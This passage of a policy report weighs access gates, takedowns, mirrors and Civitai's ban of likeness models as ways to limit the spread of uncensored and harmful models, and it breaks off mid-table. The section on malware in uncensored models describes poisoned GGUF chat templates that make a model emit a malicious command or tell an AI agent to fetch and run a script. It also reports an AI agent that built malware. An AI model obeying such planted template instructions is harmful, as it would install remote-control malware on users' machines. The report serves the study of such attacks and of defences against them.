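Meta restricted access to LLaMA, a family of language models, from its release on February 24, 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. They applied through Meta's own form, not a gate on a hub, and Meta said it would consider each case individually.

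Meta's access gate prevented public downloads of LLaMA for a week. On March 3, someone posted a torrent of the model (a link for downloading files from other users' computers) on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Someone also submitted a request on GitHub for Meta to add the torrent link to its project page, CyberScoop reported. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. People also adapted the model to run on cheaper hardware, and one programmer ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop.

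Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. In a June 2023 letter, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal said Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but the arithmetic is unfavourable to any gate that admits many people. If each approved person independently has a probability q of sharing the files, the probability that at least one of n people does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose q is one in a thousand:

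| People approved | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The value of q is invented, and it is probably higher for a popular model than for an obscure one, because more people would welcome the leak. Vetting lowers q, but a company that wants thousands of researchers to use its model would have to lower it a great deal to prevent a leak. A gate that admits only a few dozen known laboratories is much more likely to prevent one.

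Approved users can also, without leaking the model, do things the gate was meant to prevent. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned LLaMA into a chatbot on Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said his copy was a legitimate download.

### Gated originals and their copies

Ungated copies of two of Meta's later models have far fewer downloads than the gated originals, which suggests that the gates did not drive most people to the copies. The figures in the table come from early 2026 lists of Hugging Face models by Featherless, which sells access to hosted models. They appear to be download counts, but the columns have no labels.

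| Model | Meta's gated original | Copies on other accounts | Copies' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (January) | 5,853,502 | 952,785 | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (February) | 1,424,671 | 108,850 | 7% |

The first row combines three copies. The largest, from the company Unsloth, had 649,828 downloads. The second row has only one copy, from the AI group NousResearch. The table excludes compressed and altered versions, so the true share that went to other accounts is higher. Ungated copies also stay in use for a long time. NousResearch's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, a copy of the base version that Meta released in April 2024, still had 251,431 monthly downloads in August 2026.

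These figures do not measure how many people gave up at the gate, which matters most. The table would look the same whether the gate prevented no downloads or two million. Suppose everyone who downloaded a copy of Llama 3.1 did so because of the gate. If nobody gave up, the gate moved 14 percent of downloads elsewhere and prevented none. If the gate also prevented two million downloads, demand without it would have been about 8.8 million, and the gate reduced the total by 23 percent.

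Some people would choose the copies even if the originals had no gate. In jukofyork's thread *Big thanks for these "without original" uploads!*, a user thanked Unsloth for leaving out a folder that their download tool kept fetching unnecessarily. The same user also complained that the gate stopped a simpler tool, wget, from working. Researchers could separate the gate's effect from other reasons for choosing the copies by measuring Unsloth's share of downloads for models that never had a gate. If that share is also around 10 percent, gates explain little of the copies' popularity.

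The download counts may also overstate how many people pass the gate, since a user who is approved once can have a server download the original model repeatedly.

### Who gets turned away

Uploaders who review access requests manually reject some people who probably have legitimate reasons. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* (August 2026), the user hallowheart asked Meta to reverse its refusal of access to an image-analysis model. They said they worked on robotics at the Harbin Institute of Technology. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user said they had obtained a model on Meta's own site but could not get it on Hugging Face. Another user explained that Hugging Face does not normally intervene when an uploader rejects someone.

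Other users often tell people who have been rejected or kept waiting how to avoid the gate. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone who had waited a long time for several Llama models asked for help, and the reply suggested Unsloth's ungated copies. In *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, the suggestions were Unsloth, Mistral and Qwen. Forums attract people with problems, so these threads can't show how common refusals are. But a person whom Meta has rejected may need only one forum post to find the same model, so rejection does very little to keep out someone dangerous.

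Screening might matter more for biological models, where a few malicious users could do great harm. In the neighbouring field of medicine, *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 models and found that 51 percent had no gate. Models with restrictive licences tended to have one: seven of the eight with custom terms did, as did all four whose licence forbids commercial use and altered versions. One exception was Prov-GigaPath, which analyses tissue images and has a permissive licence, but whose access form requires applicants to use the model only for research.

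This pattern suggests that medical developers use gates largely to control commercial and clinical use, not to keep out people with harmful intentions. The study describes access terms but does not measure whether anyone obeyed them or how many applicants developers refused, so it is weak evidence about biological models that could help someone make a pathogen. A research-use condition relies on applicants' honesty unless the developer checks who they are, as the administrators of some medical datasets do.

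### Records of who obtained a model

Even a gate that admits everyone records who requested access. Uploaders on Hugging Face can download a report of each applicant's username, full name, email address and time of request. For some developers, this record seems to be the gate's main purpose. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models, says the models' gate records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone who obtains them can redistribute them freely.

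A record of who downloaded a model can discourage misuse only if people expect someone to act on it. Analytics India Magazine reported that the person who leaked LLaMA accidentally included a unique code that Meta used to trace leaks, but that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. The report gives little detail, and Meta may have acted privately. On a hub, the uploader receives the record, and someone who publishes uncensored models has little reason to investigate the people who download them.

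The uploader's list also omits anyone who gets the files from an approved user. Iofinova and colleagues suggest marking every downloaded copy by slightly changing its weights, so that an unauthorised copy could be traced to the account that downloaded it. Compressing or retraining the model might erase the mark, and a leaker could register under a false name. Marking would therefore work best when the gate checks identities and the leaker is careless.

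### How to measure the effect

Access reports list only people who made a request, so uploaders cannot use them to learn how many visitors a gate deters. Hugging Face could count the visitors who reach a gate and leave, but it does not seem to publish such figures. Even that count would not measure how many downloads the gate prevents, because some people who leave find a copy elsewhere and others would never have downloaded the model.

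Comparing downloads before and after an uploader adds or removes a gate can also be misleading because, according to Hugging Face, developers often gate early research versions and remove the gate at the wider release. Downloads would then rise partly because of the launch publicity.

None of the download figures above isolates the effect of a gate, but Hugging Face could measure it with an experiment. It could select several hundred comparable models, add gates to them in a random order over a few months, and compare the models that already had gates with those that didn't yet. It could also require a simple login for some models and manual approval for others, to distinguish deterrence from screening. It should count the people who download each model rather than total downloads, because a new gate immediately breaks every script without an access token, so the total would fall even if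 every script's owner later logged in.

Comparing gated models with ungated substitutes can overstate the effect of the gates, because people who are deterred may switch to the substitutes. Suppose that two similar uncensored models each have 1,000 downloads a month and the hub gates one of them. Its downloads fall to 600, while the other's rise to 1,200 because half of the people deterred switch to it. The gated model now has 50 percent fewer downloads than the other, but their combined downloads have fallen by only 200, or 20 percent of the gated model's original downloads. To avoid this error, the hub could gate whole groups of interchangeable models at once, including their repackaged copies, and compare them with groups that serve different users. It would also need to track copies on other hubs, or it would count people who switched hubs as people who gave up.

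## What does removing malware from package registries achieve?

Package registries are websites that store code for programmers to reuse. Two of the largest are npm, for the language JavaScript, and PyPI (the Python Package Index), for Python. A programmer lists the packages a program needs, and an installer such as pip downloads them, along with any packages they depend on. Unless the programmer specifies a version, the installer usually fetches the newest one.

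Because installers work automatically, malicious code in a package can reach people who have never heard of the package. The automation also makes removal more effective, since installers normally check the registry first and withdrawing a package stops most new installations at once. Removal should therefore work about as well on package registries as it can anywhere.

### How long malicious packages stay available

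*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages that attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) between 2015 and 2019. Packages were available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them, and one went unreported for 1,216 days. Of the 174 packages, 61 percent imitated the name of an existing package to catch programmers who mistyped it.

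PyPI now responds quickly once it receives a report. In 2023 it dealt with most reports within about eight hours, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). PyPI (2025) later said it had handled 66 percent of more than 2,000 reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day. These times are not comparable with the 209 days that Ohm and colleagues measured, because that period ended when a report appeared, which is when PyPI starts counting. A fast response also doesn't remove malware that nobody reports. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

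If a package is popular, removing malware within a few hours can still be too slow. In 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing key to add malware to LiteLLM, a package that programs use to connect to language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user reported it after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked it 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads, more than three times as many as the Amazon password stealer got in almost four years.

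By blocking LiteLLM's malicious versions after two and a half hours instead of a full day, PyPI prevented roughly a million downloads. The versions were getting about 780 downloads a minute, and at that rate they would have reached 1.1 million in a day. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, and nearly all of those would have continued to receive the malware.

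PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore anything published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have protected a programmer from the LiteLLM attack completely. The delay usually does little harm because people rarely need a new version immediately, unless it fixes a security flaw.

Most malicious packages attract few downloads. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 new ones on PyPI over three months, with about 39,500 downloads in total, or roughly 180 each. Many of these downloads may not have come from victims. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) examined the package yocolor, which had 116 downloads, and attributed many of them to mirrors copying it automatically. Security researchers and PyPI staff may have added others when they inspected the package. For an obscure package, such traffic can make up most of the count.

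### Blocking a package before deciding what to do with it

PyPI's administrators once had one main response to malware, which was to delete the whole project. They could rarely undo a deletion, so they had to be sure before acting. PyPI also had just one full-time security employee, and people could keep installing a reported package while the report waited over a weekend.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a faster option that the registry introduced in August 2024. When an administrator quarantines a project, installers can no longer find it and its owner can no longer change it. Administrators then review the project and either restore or delete it. Because they can easily reverse a quarantine, they can impose one on weaker evidence.

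By the end of December 2024, PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project had broken PyPI's rules because its code was deliberately hard to read, and the owner fixed it. PyPI has since automated part of the process, so reports from trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. In 2026, the system quarantined the package telnyx 3 hours and 42 minutes after malware was uploaded to it. That was slower than the response to LiteLLM, so automation does not guarantee a fast response if reports arrive late.

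Cargo and NuGet, the registries for Rust and .NET, offer a milder measure than removal that resembles delisting a model. Publishers can "unlist" a package, which makes it harder to find but still lets an installer download it if someone specifies the exact version (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries*). Unlisting would protect few victims whose programs already request that version, just as delisting a model does not affect a script that requests it by name.

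A model hub could similarly quarantine files that may contain malware. Quarantine would be less useful for uncensored models. A reviewer can establish whether a package steals passwords, but an uncensored model's page usually advertises that it answers harmful requests, so there is little for a reviewer to establish. The hub has to decide whether to allow such models at all, and a temporary block only postpones that decision.

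### The npm worm of September 2025

On September 14, 2025, someone alerted GitHub, which runs npm, to Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread by itself. When a programmer installed an infected package, the program ran and stole passwords and access keys from the computer. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it could use the key to infect that programmer's own packages, which then spread it to other people who installed them.

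GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Deletion alone would not have been enough, because the worm could automatically publish new infected packages. GitHub describes the removal as immediate but does not say how long it took. Nine days after the first alert, the US cybersecurity agency CISA was still warning organisations to change their security settings in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

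A second worm with similar methods appeared on November 24. It infected 796 packages that together had over 20 million downloads a week, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). That figure reflects the packages' usual popularity rather than downloads of the infected versions, which were available for only part of the time. Removing the first worm's packages had not prevented another attack of the same kind. Microsoft describes a later npm attack that also used stolen publishing keys to spread.

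GitHub's longer-term plan was to make stolen publishing keys less useful by limiting some of them to seven days and requiring a second proof of identity from people who publish from their own computers. These measures were meant to make it harder for attackers to publish new infected packages. Model hubs have no close equivalent for uncensored models, because anyone can make such a model on their own computer with a free tool such as Heretic and upload it from an ordinary account.

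### Copies that survive on mirrors

Many programmers download packages from a mirror, a server that regularly copies the official registry, because it is faster or because censorship blocks the original. Gu and colleagues studied 17 mirrors of six registries for a year and found that many widely used ones were out of sync with the registries they copied. One mirror of npm, run by the Chinese company Aliyun, served more than 2 billion downloads a month.

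Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, looked for 2,035 known malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI:

| Mirror | Malicious packages found | Share of the 2,035 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 82% |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 | 80% |
| Tencent | 1,362 | 67% |
| Douban | 369 | 18% |
| Kakao | 224 | 11% |
| Huawei | 88 | 4% |
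| Aliyun | 5 | 0.2% |

The highest percentages exaggerate how often malware remains available after removal. When PyPI had already deleted a package, Guo and colleagues looked for a copy on four mirrors, including Tsinghua's, and added any they found to their dataset. The 2,035 packages therefore exclude most of those that had disappeared everywhere.

Tsinghua's mirror had over 300 times as many malicious packages as Aliyun's, so an operator's choices seem to matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues explain that some mirroring software, including the popular Bandersnatch, may copy new packages but not deletions. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that PyPI also does not formally notify mirrors when it removes malware. The paper found over 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors in January 2024.

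People kept downloading many malicious packages after they were discovered. Guo and colleagues examined the download records of 861 packages and found that 31 percent had more than 100 downloads after discovery, compared with 39 percent before it. For 72 percent of the packages, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from release to discovery. This second measure is weak, because a single download by a researcher years later can make the threat seem to have lasted that long.

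A mirror can also make removal almost useless if installers normally download from it. Programmers who use the language Go usually publish their code on GitHub, but Google runs a proxy that stores copies and serves them to installers. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied attackers who copied legitimate Go packages, added malware and published them from their own accounts. By June 2025, 74 of the packages it tracked on both services had disappeared from GitHub. A month later, all 74 were still available from Google's proxy.

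Bae and Yagemann also report that at least 99.4 percent of a larger group of 1,586 packages were available from the proxy. This is weaker evidence that packages survive removal from GitHub, because they checked the proxy in July and GitHub in August, and some packages may still have been on GitHub in July. After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 more repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 package versions on the proxy.

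The proxy keeps old copies of packages so that other people's programs continue to work if a package's author deletes it. Operators of model hubs and mirrors might likewise keep copies so that research and software do not break, without meaning to preserve anything dangerous.

### Malware in uncensored models

In November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Two accounts had published the five models, which all had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names.

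The account Mir2k published two of the models. It had added a program for controlling Windows computers remotely to the end of each file, in a part that the software for running models never reads. On November 26 it changed the models' chat templates, the short scripts that format each conversation for the model. The new templates told the models to start every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would unpack the hidden program.

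The three models from the other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), when the user typed "What is", the models' templates instructed the agent to download and run a script. Someone who only chatted with the model would have seen nothing unusual.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. Düzgün calls these "victims" in the headline but notes in the article that downloads are not people. The number of infected computers was probably much lower. The Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies downloaded before November 26 contained the hidden program but not the instruction to activate it. Even after that date, users had to run a strange command themselves.

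Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But that day KIberblick found one of the malicious files in Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads. The fingerprints matched exactly, so it was the same file. As with the Go packages, removing the file from one service had left it available on another.

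Hugging Face has also acted quickly in other cases. On November 24 an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords, and about five hours later the same account returned under a new name with another malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). In March a malicious copy of a Qwen model was online for three days before halaali198 reported it and Hugging Face removed it (*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, 2026).

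Five malicious models in more than three million is a tiny share, but the scan looked for malware in GGUF files and may have missed other kinds. Attackers may favour uncensored models as a disguise because people expect to get them from accounts they don't know. One of Mir2k's models was called "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF", which made it look like a repackaged copy of a model from the well-known producer huihui-ai. One of the repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter used a similar disguise.

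### People who want the file and people who do not

Removing malware works well largely because the people who download it don't want it. Someone who mistypes a package's name wants the genuine package, and someone whose installer fetched the infected LiteLLM wanted the clean version. Once the registry removes the malware, they get a harmless version and may never notice.

In the formula R = p × e × (1 − d), displacement (d) is therefore close to 0 for malware. For an uncensored model it could be close to 1, since the people who download it want what the hub has removed. If a mirror survives, they can switch to it after the removal, which raises d. Victims of malware get it from a mirror only if they were already using that mirror. Their downloads lower p, the share of downloads that removal from the main site can affect.

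Suppose that a malicious package and an uncensored model each have 1,000 downloads a month, 900 from the main site and 100 from a mirror. The main site removes both, and the mirror keeps its copies. None of the package's victims switch to the mirror, but 70 percent of the people who wanted the model do:

| | Malicious package | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads from the main site (p) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
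| Share of those that removal blocks (e) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of deterred users who get it elsewhere (d) | 0 | 0.7 |
| Net reduction (R) | 90% | 27% |

In this invented example, the same removal can be more than three times as effective against malware, even if the site acts just as fast and the mirror is just as slow.

The Mir2k models combine both cases. People who downloaded them wanted an uncensored model but did not want a program that controls their computer. By disabling the models, Hugging Face probably stopped nearly all new downloads of the hidden program, apart from any copies elsewhere. The same people could still download thousands of other uncensored models from the site. For this single removal, d was therefore close to 0 for the malware and probably close to 1 for uncensored models in general.

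Security researchers are among the few people who download malicious packages on purpose, and they often cannot find the ones that have been removed. Ohm and colleagues searched old mirrors, internet archives and research collections for 469 known malicious packages and obtained only 174 (37 percent). They recovered 90 percent of those from RubyGems, 29 percent from npm and none of ten from Maven Central, a registry for Java. For *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024), researchers searched 23 mirrors and had files for 9,141 of 23,730 packages (39 percent).

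These results suggest that removal can make an obscure file hard to get, even for experts who want it. Removal is less likely to work on popular models, because many people have a reason to keep and share them, and independent publishers often offer copies of the same one. But models are much larger than packages. Nearly all the malicious Go packages were under 500 kilobytes, while a compressed model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, at least 7,000 times as much. A mirror can easily store every package, but storing every model is expensive, so the less popular uncensored models may be as hard to recover as old malware.

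Dangerous models are also harder for a hub to find because the people who download them want them. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM within hours because its users felt threatened by the malware. Someone who gets the uncensored model they wanted has no reason to report it. Hubs can still rely on reports from researchers and journalists, but they may cover only a few notorious examples. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

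Cases such as Mir2k could reduce displacement somewhat by making people warier of unfamiliar sites. A hub that removes malware but leaves uncensored models online makes those models safer to download, which removes this reason for caution. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the risk of malware deters.

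## What happened when Civitai banned models of real people?

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, banned all models that imitate real people. The ban is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a model hub, because Civitai removed a whole category of models within weeks and did so under pressure from payment companies, not because users had lost interest. If downloads of such models fell afterwards, the ban was probably the cause, but nobody seems to have published the download figures.

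### Likeness models before the ban

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024. Most models on the site are add-ons to image generators. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is made by training a small set of extra weights on pictures of one subject while leaving the generator's own weights unchanged. Anyone who loads the LoRA with the generator can then create pictures of that subject in any scene they describe. An add-on whose subject is a real person is called a likeness model.

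*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. These models had 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 433 each. Of about 2,000 likeness models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the study examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

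Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached almost the same total in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They counted 33,804 add-ons in January 2025 that carried Civitai's flag for a real person, and identified 8,243 of the people depicted. Both counts rely on Civitai labels, so they would miss unlabeled models.

The 100 most popular likeness models accounted for just under 10 percent of downloads, so removing only those would have left most of the demand unaffected. Hawkins and colleagues also found that the models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975, but half had uploaded only one. According to the tutorials and model descriptions they examined, someone could make a likeness model with as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

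Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its site but allowed models that could produce them elsewhere. Civitai lets users offer payment for a model or image they want, and it had already prohibited requests for depictions of real people in August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued despite the rule.

### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai sells a virtual currency that users spend to generate images, so it depends on companies that process card payments. In April 2025, under pressure from these companies, it stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai thus tried a form of downranking about a month before it turned to removal.

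That was not enough for Civitai to keep its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking card payments on May 23. Civitai announced the ban on May 22. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to happen that week. Uploaders could still get their own models for a short time.

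The ban covered every depiction of a real person, so it also removed models with legitimate uses, such as satire of politicians. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The article predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

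The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the decision and expected all of the roughly 35,000 models in its study to disappear. Civitai deleted more than that, at least 50,000 likeness models, according to 404 Media, which attributes the figure to Wagner and Cetinic's research. New uploads explain most of the difference. Users uploaded almost 2,400 likeness models in December 2024, and at that rate the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May.

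Payment companies can also put pressure on several hubs at once, which leaves users fewer places to go. Many people moved their models from Civitai to a rival hub, Tensor.Art. In July 2025, Tensor.Art also came under pressure from payment companies and "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. This pressure works only on sites that need to take payments, so it doesn't affect volunteers who share files for free.

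### One in ten models found again

Civitai's users had several weeks' warning. They began organising an archive on the chat service Discord in early May, when Civitai indicated that its rules would have to change. They worked faster after it announced the ban. They copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face, and some used a program to do this in batches. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

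Before the ban, Hugging Face hosted few likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues had counted those based on two popular image generators, excluding any with very few downloads, and found 197 on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. Most of the 5,000 were therefore probably new to Hugging Face.

If Civitai deleted 50,000 models and 5,000 of them turned up again, about one in ten had a known copy two months later. The share with a surviving copy could be much higher, because the 5,000 were only those that one journalist found on one hub through one index. Other copies may have been on smaller hubs, in private chat groups or on the computers of people who had downloaded them before the ban.

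The share of models saved is also a poor measure of the share of users who found a copy. Volunteers may have saved the most popular models first. Before the ban, the 100 most downloaded likeness models were only 0.3 percent of the total but had almost 10 percent of the downloads, so the most popular tenth of the models could satisfy far more than a tenth of the demand. But many former users may never have learned that the copies existed.

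More than one in ten of the people depicted probably had at least one model survive, because many of them were the subject of several. If each deleted model had a 10 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 19 percent for a person with two models (1 − 0.9²) and 34 percent for a person with four. The real figure could be higher or lower, because volunteers did not choose models at random.

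### Copies that nobody could find by searching

The copies on Hugging Face had generic names such as "Test model", and nothing on their pages identified the people depicted, so searching the hub for a celebrity's name would not have found them. People had to find them through a separate website that matched the deleted models to their new addresses.

In effect, the uploaders had delisted their own models. This made the models harder for casual users to find, but also hid them from Hugging Face's moderators and from the people depicted. When a hub delists a model itself, its moderators at least know which model is hidden.

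The separate index also weakened the effect of this delisting. Anyone who knew about the index could search it by name almost as easily as on Civitai, and people could learn about it from a link posted on a forum. The copies therefore probably stayed out of reach of people who would only have browsed Civitai, but not of people in communities that share such models.

Hugging Face could probably have found many of the copies. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models includes a fingerprint for each file, and any file that volunteers copied unchanged would have the same fingerprint on Hugging Face.

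### The archive a year later

In 2025, Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copies, and it does not seem to have published how many it has removed since. Studies from 2026 show that an archive of deleted image models still relied on Hugging Face for storage.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 models from eight hubs whose descriptions advertised uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Most were for sexual images, and only 935 were for imitating real people. The archive linked to copies of some of these models on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 such files to 942 repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80 percent of the repositories had missing or empty descriptions, so moderators who relied on descriptions would have missed them. But Hugging Face could have disrupted much of the archive by acting against those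 accounts.

The 935 likeness models are far fewer than the 34,000 on Civitai before the ban, which suggests that openly advertised likeness models had become rarer. But the two counts are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues searched for a limited set of keywords and would have missed copies with generic names and blank pages.

Much of the copying also happened before the ban. Wang and colleagues found that the archive added a large number of models from Civitai on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. Because so many models arrived in one day, I think a bulk import by the archive is more likely than thousands of separate decisions by uploaders.

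Two later percentages look like updates of the one-in-ten estimate, but they measure something else:

| Study | Figure | Share of which models |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, July 2025 | About 10% | Likeness models deleted by Civitai that had a known copy on Hugging Face |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 12% | Harmful image models in the study that were still available through the archive after a ban elsewhere |
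| *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026 | 63% | Models shared on 4chan through an archive that the original hub had deleted at least once |

The last row comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which examined links to models on the message board 4chan. Of 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, about 60 percent imitated a particular person and 98.7 percent came through the same archive. Only the first row shows how many deleted models survived. The other two rows cover only models that were still available, so they leave out every model that disappeared completely. They show that people who still shared such models relied heavily on the archive, but not how many people had given up.

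### Did people make fewer fake images?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers the same months but different events. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large website for such images, shut down. The researchers tracked three other forums until the end of September.

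For each forum, they combined activity in several other pornographic sections into a weighted average that closely followed the deepfake section before the two events. This average, called a synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in the deepfake section without them. Actual activity was higher:

| Forum section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
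| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Civitai's ban took effect early in this period, so it evidently did not stop activity on these forums from growing. But the forums might have grown faster without it. Some of the growth may also have come from former MrDeepfakes users looking for a new site, and activity on Website A began to rise before the House vote. The study counts posts, not model downloads, so it cannot isolate the effect of the ban.

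Some people can also make such images without a ready-made likeness model by training their own, and experienced forum members help newcomers learn. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) links these "educators" to 56.3 percent of cases in which a forum member began creating such images. The paper still treats Civitai's ban as evidence that hosting services can act effectively.

Other tools need only a photograph. xAI's chatbot Grok generated about three million sexualised images in roughly two weeks around New Year 2026, according to 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt*. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman on request. Even if someone had counted the victims in 2026, the total would be weak evidence about the ban, because these tools could have increased it while the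 ban reduced the use of likeness models.

### Data that would measure the effect

When a hub removes models, the reduction in their spread depends only on displacement (R = 1 − d). Estimating that reduction requires knowing how many downloads models of real people would have had without the ban, and how many their copies and substitutes received elsewhere.

Hawkins and colleagues' data give a rough starting point for the first number. The 14.9 million downloads over 26 months come to about 570,000 a month, though the rate was probably higher by 2025 because there were more models. Civitai could improve the estimate with its daily records. Models of fictional characters would make a useful comparison, since the ban did not cover them and new image generators should affect demand for both kinds. If their downloads rose by 5 percent after May, downloads of likeness models would probably have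 risen by a similar amount without the ban.

The second number would have to come mainly from Hugging Face and the archive. Hugging Face's public download counter covers a whole repository, and about a third of the repositories that Wang and colleagues traced held more than 100 model files each, so the counter can't show which files people downloaded. Hugging Face could find that out from its server logs, and the archive's operators could count how many people looked up each deleted model.

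Suppose that likeness models would have had 600,000 downloads a month without the ban, and that copies received 180,000 a month after it. Displacement would be 0.3, and the ban would have reduced downloads by 70 percent, or 420,000 a month. But if users had made 840,000 extra downloads during the weeks of warning, the ban would have taken two months to offset them. These figures are invented, except that the 600,000 is roughly realistic.

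Researchers could also use Civitai's records to compare the effects of downranking and removal, because the site applied both to the same models. The fall in downloads between late April and May 22 would indicate the effect of making the models harder to find. Stockpiling would hide part of that effect, so researchers should analyze people who downloaded one or two models separately from those who downloaded hundreds. They should also account for Civitai blocking visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025, which reduced downloads of every kind of model.

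Outsiders could measure availability without any company's records. They could randomly sample the 8,243 people Wagner and Cetinic identified and check every few months whether a model of each person was still obtainable and how long it took to find. They could also measure demand by repeating Ghosh and colleagues' count of paid requests. Before the ban, 323 of 4,847 requests on Civitai were for depictions of real people. If similar requests became more common on other sites after the ban, that would suggest people could no longer find the models they wanted and were paying others to make new ones.

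## How many users move to mirrors and torrents?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people get a model elsewhere after a hub restricts it. Researchers have counted the copies that remain, which shows that people could switch but not how many did. Research on film piracy comes closer to measuring this because it tracked the same people before and after a site closed. When German police shut down the country's largest illegal streaming site in 2011, its users seem to have moved about two thirds of their visits to other sites. When British internet providers blocked dozens of sites at once, users seem to have had more trouble finding replacements.

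### Five substitutes and what they cost

A person who cannot get a model from its usual page has at least five alternatives:

| Substitute | Finding it | Size and speed | Trust | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
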